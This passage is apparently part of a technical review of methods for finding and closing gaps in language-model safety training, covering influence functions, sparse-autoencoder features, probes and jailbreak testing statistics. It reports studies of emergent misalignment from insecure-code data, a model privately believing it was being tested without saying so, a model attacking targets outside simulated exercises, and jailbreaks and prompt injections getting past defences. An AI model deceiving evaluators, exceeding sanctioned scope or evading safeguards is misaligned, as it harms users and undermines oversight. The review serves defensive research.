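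A peculiar genre of crude fan fiction posed a similar problem. Removing the relevant preference pairs made almost no difference, and Bhalla and colleagues then found many more such examples in the SFT data. A developer who finds a bad example in one training stage should therefore search the earlier stages too.

They attribute these failures mainly to overlap between concepts. Their formula treats each part of the reward as independent, but flattery about physics is hard to separate from politeness or from flattery in general. The same happened with formatting, where discouraging bold text also reduced tables and emojis. Using SAE features instead of linear probes affected the other styles less but also removed less of the targeted style.

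### Influence functions and concept directions

Preferred and rejected answers make the comparison easy, but SFT data have only one answer per prompt. An influence function can work with either kind of data. It estimates how giving a training example z slightly more weight would change some measure of behaviour φ:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training loss, and H describes how the loss curves as the model's parameters change. The influence resembles the gradient similarity described earlier, but is corrected for curvature. For a model with one parameter, if φ has a slope of 2, the loss has a slope of −3 and H is 6, then the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. This is positive, so training on the example would increase the behaviour.

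Usually φ is the model's loss on one test answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out that this choice of φ often finds training examples that share words with the test answer rather than the behaviour behind it. They instead set φ to the strength of a concept in the model's activations, v · a, where a is the activation and v is the concept's direction, taken from a linear probe or an SAE feature. A developer can then look for examples that strengthen malice or flattery in general.

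Concept Influence takes about as long as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues also derive two cheaper approximations. One is projection difference, a screening method from Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. It scores a training answer y by comparing it with the answer y′ that the model would already give:

score = v · [a(x,y) − a(x,y′)]

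If the training answer scores 4 for malice and the model's own answer scores 1, the difference is 3. If both score 4, the difference is zero, so the model has little to learn from the example. DataRx uses the same kind of comparison to choose refusals. The second approximation, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer, so it would score both examples 4.

Scoring 1,000 training examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. If these times scale linearly with the number of examples, scoring 260,000 on the same hardware would take about 84 hours with influence functions or Concept Influence, ten hours with projection difference and four with the vector filter.

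The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on four data sets, each half harmless and half bad. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four sets, and the approximations often did about as well as influence functions.

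Some bad examples do more harm than others. Kowal and colleagues report that training on the full insecure code dataset produced an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a subset of the most influential examples produced about 10%. A developer who counts bad examples without ranking them by influence could misjudge the risk.

They also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a public set of real conversations. Training on all of it raised Qwen's score for following instructions from 38% to 67% but increased harmful answers by about two percentage points. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest made Qwen similarly good at following instructions, with substantially fewer harmful answers. The faster methods are less reliable when the training data and the behaviour of interest come from very different domains. This is a serious limitation because OOD failures often appear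 far from the data that caused them. Kowal and colleagues recommend the slower, gradient-based methods in such cases.

Rankings of training examples may also need updating for each new model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that influence scores worked best for filtering the data of the model they were computed on and only partly carried over to other models. A harmfulness score that needed no access to the model's internals also identified examples that mattered, so it makes sense to try that kind of score first.

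### From a bad answer to a feature

OpenAI researchers have a method for finding which features cause a bad answer, without tracing the behaviour to particular training examples. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start with a model that answers the same prompt sometimes well and sometimes badly. For each SAE feature, or latent, they estimate how much the bad answer's loss would rise if the feature returned to its average level:

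attribution = −(g · d) × [(a − ā) · d]

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation a, ā is the average activation, and d is the feature's direction. If g · d is −0.5 and the feature is 2 above its average, the attribution is 1, so the feature made the bad answer more likely. Subtracting the feature's attribution for the good answer leaves the part specific to the bad answer.

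Researchers used an attribution method on 35 pairs of answers from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information, and picked the 100 features whose attributions differed most between the paired answers. As a baseline, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They then strengthened or suppressed each feature and graded the new answers. The attribution method found more features that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

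The top feature was the same in a second experiment, which used a model that inappropriately validated users' beliefs. This feature responds to provocative, extreme language, and strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% in the first experiment and inappropriate validation by 40% in the second.

The attribution formula saves a great deal of computation, because testing the features directly would take a separate run for each of about two million. The steering and grading that follow take more computation, so the researchers did them only for the selected features. A developer could use the result for data curation by searching the training set for examples that activate the harmful features, removing those examples and retraining the model, though Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test this.

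### Removing examples close to toxic features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, did remove examples and retrain. They start from the observation that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If training strengthens one feature by an amount α, another feature j changes by roughly

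Δfⱼ ≈ α (dⱼ · d)

where d and dⱼ are the two directions. If d · dⱼ is 0.2, strengthening an "insecure code" feature by 5 also strengthens the neighbouring feature by 1. In Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity to features for toxic language was 0.209 for insecure code features and 0.047 for secure code features. This fits the explanation, but Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it by changing the distance between features.

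To test the filter, they mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples whose activations were closest to the toxic features, and trained the model on the rest. They then counted its misaligned answers to a fixed set of open-ended questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma 2 2B | Misaligned answers, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All secure and insecure code | 87 | 62 |
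| Random half removed | 84 | 53 |
| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | – |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 27 |

For the smaller model, misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, which is the 34.5% reduction reported in the study. In a separate run, the same model trained only on secure code gave 56 misaligned answers, so the filter may have removed nearly all the harm that came from the insecure examples.

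The filter beat the language-model judge by only two answers, which is too few to show that the filter is better. The judge also had poor instructions, which were to look for violence, hate, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely buggy or badly written. Much of the insecure code gave every user full access to a file, so a judge asked about security flaws might well have done better than the filter. The filter also needs an SAE and access to the model's activations, and it discarded half of the data in this experiment.

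### Removing harmful examples and adding missing ones

All the data experiments in this section remove examples, give them less weight or select a subset. Tracing methods can't identify examples that are missing from the training data, and none of the experiments tests whether adding examples for a missing language, format or situation would close a gap. Reward shaping comes closest, because it can strengthen a behaviour beyond what the data would otherwise teach, but it still needs some examples of that behaviour.

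Removing individual bad examples may not be enough even when the data caused the problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can become misaligned after training on answers that were appropriate in their original context. An answer that suits a novelist may be harmful to someone who intends to follow it, and a filter that checks each example on its own would not flag it. In such cases, adding a contrasting example may work better, as with the boundary pairs described earlier.

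If the preferred response in a pair complies with a dangerous request and the rejected one is a good refusal, a developer could also make the pair useful by swapping the labels instead of deleting it. The fictional requests in Dolci look suitable for this, provided that the developer keeps pairs in which a harmless story request gets a helpful answer. Bhalla and colleagues did not try swapping labels, though Goodfire plans to work on rewriting data and predicting what models will learn from the new version.

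## Where internal signals fail and what simpler methods achieve

Using a model's activations to choose training data takes extra work. The developer needs access to the model's internals, often an SAE, and some way to find out what its features mean. To justify that work, an internal signal has to lead to a safer model than three simpler methods do with the same number of examples:

- Random choice from the same pool, which shows how much the pool itself contributes.
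- Text embeddings, which can also spread a selection over many topics but don't require access to the model.
- A language-model judge that reads the candidates, with clear instructions about what to look for.

The competing data sets should have the same kind of answers and the same share of harmless prompts, and training should use the same settings for each. The comparison should also include over-refusal. The test attacks should appear neither in the training data nor in the text that the developer used to find the features. The second condition is easy to miss. In *Less is Safer*, for example, the data used to retrain the SAE included prompts from the test sets.

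*Less is Safer* includes no comparison with a language-model judge, and *Qwen-Scope* includes no test on jailbreaks from another source, so neither meets the whole standard.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAE features and linear probes detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labeled harmful jailbreak prompts as harmful even when the model answered them. They expected SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

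The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public set with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Some used one of four jailbreaks, and others put a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the request. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other data sets and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts properly. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

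Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, it scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

This test measured detection, so it doesn't rule out using features to choose data. A dictionary that is bad at detecting harmful intent in general could still be used to find that no training example involves legal loopholes. But if 20 features can't reliably identify harmful intent, the number of active features may be a poor measure of how well a data set covers it.

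SAEs did help the team clean its data. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless examples, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such formatting differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. A developer could check safety data the same way, even with an SAE from a different model.

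*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), a parallel study, suggests that finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data doesn't require an SAE either, since simple methods did about as well. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual data sets, but adding them to a group of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the first authors describe these results as "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. They also warn that a low reconstruction loss may not mean that an SAE is useful.

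Later studies have not overturned the result for SAEs, but they have made the linear probe's near-perfect score look less typical.

### Probes and unfamiliar wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models, using Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples and one of two public prompt sets as the harmful ones. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar data, but detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets.

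The two studies used different measures, which may explain some of the contrast. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above 0. If the harmful prompts in a new data set score about −1 and the harmless ones about −6, the AUROC is 1 but the probe misses every harmful prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds don't transfer from one data set to another.

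The threshold probably isn't the whole explanation, though. When trained on ForbiddenQuestions, one of the two training sets, six of the seven probes flagged a smaller share of harmful requests from HarmBench than of harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. The probe for Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless prompts, so some harmless prompts scored higher than almost every harmful one.

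To see what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three of the models still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. On the two sets that GPT-4o then reworded, the share fell to 17% or less. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words.

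A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data. Wording alone is therefore enough to do well on such a test, though the probes may also have used other information.

The training examples may be more at fault than the activations. DeepMind trained its probe on several jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that contained harmful text, so neither a jailbreak's style nor an alarming word was enough to predict the label. This may be why the probe generalised better, although the studies also used different models and layers. Boundary pairs stop a chat model from relying on superficial cues, and they should do the same for a probe.

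*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that a probe trained on a base model ranked prompts about as well on two models derived from it, even though further training had rotated the direction for harm by up to 35 degrees. The probes clearly beat keyword methods on prompts designed to defeat them, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

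Another remedy is to ask the model to classify the prompt, then read the model's activations. Tillman and Mossing found in 2025 that this improved safety monitoring on unfamiliar data for a version of GPT-4o. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds that such an instruction also helps probes detect malicious prompts in data sets left out of training, even when it contains no words associated with attacks. The paper doesn't claim that the instruction eliminates the drop in performance on unfamiliar data. A probe used this way resembles a language-model judge, so a judge given the same instruction is an obvious baseline.

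A probe trained on known harmful prompts may mostly find others with similar wording when used for data curation. A developer who uses one to sort candidate prompts should also read a random sample of those it rejects.

### Missing, split and outdated features

SAEs don't need labelled examples, but their dictionaries can be badly incomplete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic activations built from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

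Both figures can be true if a few features account for most of the variance. Suppose ten of 100 independent features each have a variance of 7 and the other 90 each have a variance of 0.3. An SAE that finds only the first ten explains 70 ÷ 97, or 72%, of the variance but misses 90% of the features. If rare harms correspond to weak or rarely active features, an SAE could miss them in the same way. A data set could then cover 100% of the SAE's features and still contain nothing about a harm the SAE missed.

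Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than synthetic ones. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers can't make the same check there.

An SAE can also split a concept among several features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, with one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Each label is roughly right for only part of the range. If threat severity is split the same way, a developer could see an active "violent threat" feature and not notice that the data contain no veiled threats. Concepts split among many features would also count more heavily in a coverage score than concepts with only one.

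Goodfire suggests grouping features that tend to be active together, as Bhalla and colleagues did to analyse preference data. Grouping recovered several such structures in Llama 3.1 8B, but it can't restore a concept that none of the features represent.

Internal signals can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three concepts, where the training data paired the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. SAEs failed to reconstruct the missing pair even when training supplied the correct features. Sparse coding succeeded by searching for the best few features separately for each activation instead of using one fixed encoder. The paper also finds that linear probes can fail on new combinations when there are more concepts than dimensions. This matters for jailbreaks because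 many of them combine techniques that the safety data cover only separately.

Safety training can also make a dictionary out of date. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 2,000 plain harmful requests from *WildJailbreak*, paired with refusals. The table shows the cosine similarity of activations and of SAE features before and after training, where 1 means no change in direction.

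| Layer | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Some of the change in the features may be trivial, because a tiny shift in an activation can switch a feature near its threshold on or off. The old labels may therefore still be right, but a developer who uses features to measure progress should recompute them after each round of training and check that the labels still fit. A developer who only wants to describe the variety of the text can avoid the problem by keeping the original model and SAE fixed.

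### Active features and safe behaviour

A model can still act unsafely when a correctly labelled feature is active. The DeepMind probe could detect harmful intent in jailbreak prompts whether or not the model refused them. The new examples in *Qwen-Scope* activated almost all the target features without making the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

Amplifying features, as Shi and colleagues did for other tasks, can show which ones affect behaviour. A version for safety could use

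effect of feature f = refusal rate with f amplified − refusal rate without the change

The developer would calculate this separately for harmful and harmless prompts. A feature that raises refusal rates equally on both probably makes the model more cautious in general, while one that raises them only on harmful prompts may help it recognise harm.

The size of such effects varies widely. Amplifying the best mathematics feature raised accuracy by 12 points on Gemma 2 2B but by less than two on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Even a large effect shows only what the feature does in the current model. The developer still has to train on the selected examples to find out how they change the model.

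### Blind spots inherited from safety data

Comparing safety data with ordinary text is a convenient way to find safety features, but it can't find a harm that the safety data omit. For instance, the scoring rule in *Less is Safer* can't select a feature that is inactive in all the safety prompts.

*Qwen-Scope* partly avoids this by having a language model judge features from their labels, but that depends on accurate labels and on the judge recognising that an unfamiliar topic could be dangerous. FAC Synthesis uses a large reference set instead, so it can only find what that set contains.

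A developer can test for this problem by leaving one attack family out of both the feature-discovery data and the training data. If the selected examples still protect against that attack better than an equal number of random ones, the features have captured something beyond the known attacks.

### Random choice at scale

Random data selection is often hard to beat. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which elaborate selection methods often brought negligible gains over it at large scale. They also compared it with three methods that don't use SAEs, on three tasks and three models, and random selection did better in eight of the 27 comparisons.

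The SAE method beat random choice in all nine comparisons, but by very different amounts. On translation with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 78.45 and random choice scored 70.78. With Qwen3 8B, the scores were much closer, at 83.07 and 82.61. None of these tasks tested safety.

There is a simple reason why careful selection should matter less as a data set grows. If a share f of the pool consists of some rare kind of request, the chance that a random sample of n examples contains at least one is roughly

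1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a kind of example makes up 0.1% of the pool, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 10,000 has a more than 99.99% chance. One example may not be enough to teach the model anything, but the larger sample would contain about ten. Selection is therefore most useful when the budget is small or the important examples are very rare, but if the pool contains none, someone has to write them.

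### Finding gaps in benchmarks

SAEs can be useful without improving training directly. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use them to look for topics that a set of tests leaves out. They add up each feature's activation over a benchmark, adjusting for the length of each example, and compare it with the average:

coverage of feature c = total activation of c ÷ average total activation of all features

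If three features have totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average is 3 and their coverage is 2, 1 and 0. The third is missing from the benchmark. (This differs from the feature coverage of a training set, which only counts how many features are active.)

A second formula uses the activations to break down a model's results:

performance on c = Σ(result × activation of c) ÷ Σ(activation of c)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on a question the model answers correctly and 1 on a question it gets wrong. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the model's performance on that feature is 0.75.

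The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias. They found 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, that were missing from all ten. These included features for asking for more information and for explaining the assistant's own limitations. A feature for keeping professional boundaries in role play was among the least covered. The model also scored poorly on features related to politely refusing requests.

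The ten benchmarks' thin coverage of role play isn't surprising, since none of them was a collection of jailbreaks. A low score on a feature doesn't prove that the concept caused the errors, because the feature may simply occur in hard questions. Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't find gaps for concepts absent from the SAE.

These weaknesses do less harm in testing than in training. A developer could run the prompts from a safety test grid through the method, pick the missing features that look relevant and write a few prompts for each. A useless suggestion only adds a few extra tests. The method also works on models without their own SAE, by using one from another model.

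### A shift towards near-term uses

The largest interpretability teams have also moved towards work whose results they can check. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026 that the team now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that less of models' thinking now appears in their writing. Another is that Anthropic needs to explain incidents such as its models' attacks on real systems, and the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team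 also wants to anticipate how training will affect alignment, a goal close to that of data curation.

A newer kind of tool translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions aren't limited to a fixed dictionary. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

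Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, so a plausible description could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect activations directly. A developer who uses such a tool to explain a failure should test the explanation before writing new training data, by changing the prompt accordingly and seeing whether the model's answers change.

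## Checking that a gap has closed

After retraining a model to close a gap, a developer has to check that the gap has closed and that nothing else has got worse. The developer needs to set a pass mark for each test before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, on learning that 3% of attacks still work, the developer may decide that 3% was acceptable all along. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering the harms, the failure rate to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule in advance.

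It makes sense to measure attack success first, then over-refusal, general ability and other safety behaviours. Testers who adapt to the model cost the most, so they can wait until the model has passed the cheaper tests. The developer should also run every test on the old checkpoint, because a test that the old checkpoint passes can't show that the repair worked.

### Four levels of test

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful questions about the past. The test prompts can differ from the training examples to four degrees:

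| Level | Test prompts | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New requests in the trained form | Past-tense questions about harms that the training set omits | The model learned more than the individual requests |
| 2 | New variants of a known form | Questions about the future | The repair covers small changes that an attacker might try first |
| 3 | A held-out attack family | Encoded requests | The repair carries over to at least one different kind of attack |
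| 4 | Attacks invented after training | Jailbreaks that appeared after the developer fixed the training data | The repair has held against what attackers have invented so far |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their past-tense repair only at level 1. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues tested levels 1 and 2. They used separate sets of harmful requests for training and for each test, so a guard model could not pass by recognising a request from training. Attacks generally succeeded more often at level 2 than at level 1.

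Level 3 depends on what counts as a family, since two jailbreaks with different names may use the same trick. Maple and colleagues use a taxonomy that sorts single-turn jailbreaks by how they work, into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Holding out a whole family is a harder test than holding out one mechanism while training on similar ones. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out family for any other decision, such as choosing a checkpoint or setting a guard model's threshold.

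Nobody can run level 4 on the day training ends. A developer can keep a copy of the model and test it on attacks that appear later, or pay people to invent new ones. Defences often do badly at this level. Peng and colleagues note that attackers have publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used attack detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen examples, its F1 was 0.000 because it caught none of the harmful ones. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation, although the two tests may also differ in the kind of prompt they contain.

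### Side effects

At every level, the over-refusal test needs harmless prompts in the same forms as the attacks, to catch a model that refuses prompts because of their form. Maple and colleagues also recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

Some repairs reduce general ability only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, accuracy on the tasks generally changed by no more than about two points. Consistency training sometimes reduced general ability far more, so the developer has to measure the loss for each repair.

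Good results for one kind of harm may not apply to others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in preventing a few kinds of misuse.

The developer should also retest behaviour unrelated to refusing users. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The institute had turned off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, so the result applies to the model alone, not the whole product. There is no evidence that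 a safety repair caused the increase, but a test of refusals alone would have missed it.

### How much a clean result proves

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A model that fails in none of 300 trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of trials. At a 1% rate, a million such requests from users would produce about 10,000 failures.

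Kaur calculates that bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, while lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, which could help when plain sampling would take too long.

Comparing two fairly safe models is harder still. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test with a few hundred prompts can confirm that a large gap has shrunk, but it can't reliably show which of two good repairs is better.

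A low failure rate per attempt also adds up when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

Both calculations depend on independence, which often fails. Prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 of them contain less information than 300 unrelated prompts. A standard correction is

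effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 30 templates, ten prompts each and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 1.9, or about 158. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a statistical model that represents the clusters directly. A run without failures can't reveal ρ, because every result is the same, but the old checkpoint's failures can provide an estimate.

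The success rate over repeated attempts can be higher or lower than 33%. If 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, 20 attempts at each request still succeed on only 2% of them. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 33%. Real models probably fall between these cases. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when each prompt was answered ten times, nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible harm score.

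Developers also need to say what they counted as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers could estimate how many prompts had a problem, but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

The number of expected failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates it under three definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds other non-refusals, and the third also adds gibberish. The second definition matters most for Gemma, because these other non-refusals made up 14.14% of its answers. The third matters more for GPT-OSS, which wrote gibberish 6.10% of the time.

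A zero-failure bound also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge catches only 65% of them, the 1% bound becomes about 1.5%. The weakest judge in Gao's comparison caught 6%, which would raise the bound to about 17%. Maple and colleagues withheld each system's results for individual hazards partly because any margin of error they could report would have left out the judge's mistakes.

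### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

A fixed benchmark becomes less informative once developers train on it. Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 public jailbreaks and the developer trains it to refuse those 40 prompts. Its measured failure rate could fall to zero even if it still fails on 40% of new jailbreaks.

Public judges have the same weakness, because a developer can train a model to write answers that a particular judge labels safe. MLCommons therefore keeps its attack prompts and the details of its judges private. The underlying harmful requests still come from a public practice set, so a model may have been trained on the requests but not on their disguised versions.

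Benchmarks can also cover a narrow range of prompts. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A 1% bound from a benchmark therefore applies to requests like those in the benchmark and may not hold for everything users send. The comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because most of the users weren't attacking the model.

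Adaptive testers respond to the model's refusals, so they can find failures that nobody listed in advance. A comparison in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. Franco tested Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Model | Fixed attacks, share of attempts | Strongest adaptive attack, share of requests |
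|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.0% |

The columns have different units because each request faced six fixed attacks, while an adaptive attack could try many prompts for one request. The gap remains after adjusting for the six fixed attacks per request. Even if every successful fixed attack had broken a different request, the fixed attacks would have broken only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

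Adaptive attempts succeeded less often against Fable 5 largely because it answered only 56% of them, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among the prompts each model answered, Franco found success rates of 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5 on harmless prompts in the same style would show whether it was judging the requests well or refusing too much.

Similarly, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defences against instructions hidden in an agent's inputs had low attack success on a fixed test but let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The adaptive test used only 40 cases, and the 50% overstates the average risk because all of them came from a subset already known to be vulnerable.

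Human testers can also measure how much effort an attack takes. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. They share their findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain requests. A developer can compare the effort needed before and after a repair, even if the testers eventually succeed both times.

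A failed attack sets only a lower limit on the effort needed to break a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the group ran, and that it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. This is compatible with Franco's results for Fable 5, because FAR.AI was looking for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while Franco counted individual harmful answers across ten broad kinds of harm.

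An adaptive campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. For a second trial, another tester has to start without the first tester's notes.

The value of a failed campaign as evidence depends on whether it would have succeeded on a model that still had the gap. Suppose a campaign breaks such a model 90% of the time and a repaired one 10% of the time. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the gap is still open by nine, because failure is nine times as likely on the repaired model (90% versus 10%). If the campaign would break a repaired model 85% of the time, failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Running the campaign several times on the old checkpoint gives an estimate of its success rate when the gap is open. Its success rate on a repaired model is harder to estimate, because that requires a model already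 known to be safe enough.

### Gaps that reopen

Later training can undo a repair even when the new data are harmless. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes fine-tuning three open models for one pass through Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the average harmfulness of their answers to harmful requests without a jailbreak, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5 32B, substantially higher than before.

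Training settings affect how much safety a model loses. In the DataRx study, Zhang and colleagues also compared two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model. Raising the rate tenfold greatly increased the loss of safety for all three models on most tasks. It also tended to improve accuracy on the tasks, so a customer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to choose the higher rate. The Dolly experiment used a higher rate than both, and a lower one might have done less harm.

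A new release can also do worse than the previous one, as Fable 5.1 did against the persuasion attack mentioned earlier. That result also comes from Franco's study, which used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. The newer attacker may explain part of the difference.

A developer should keep a set of test prompts for every closed gap and run it after any further training. A customer who fine-tunes the model needs to do the same, because the developer tested the model before those changes. After a new pretraining run, the developer should run the full test grid, since the prompts that cause failures vary between runs.

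These retests can be small if their purpose is to catch a large regression. If the failure rate has risen to 5%, 60 independent prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. False alarms become more likely as more gaps are retested. If each of 20 retests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The developer should therefore confirm a failure on fresh prompts before retraining.

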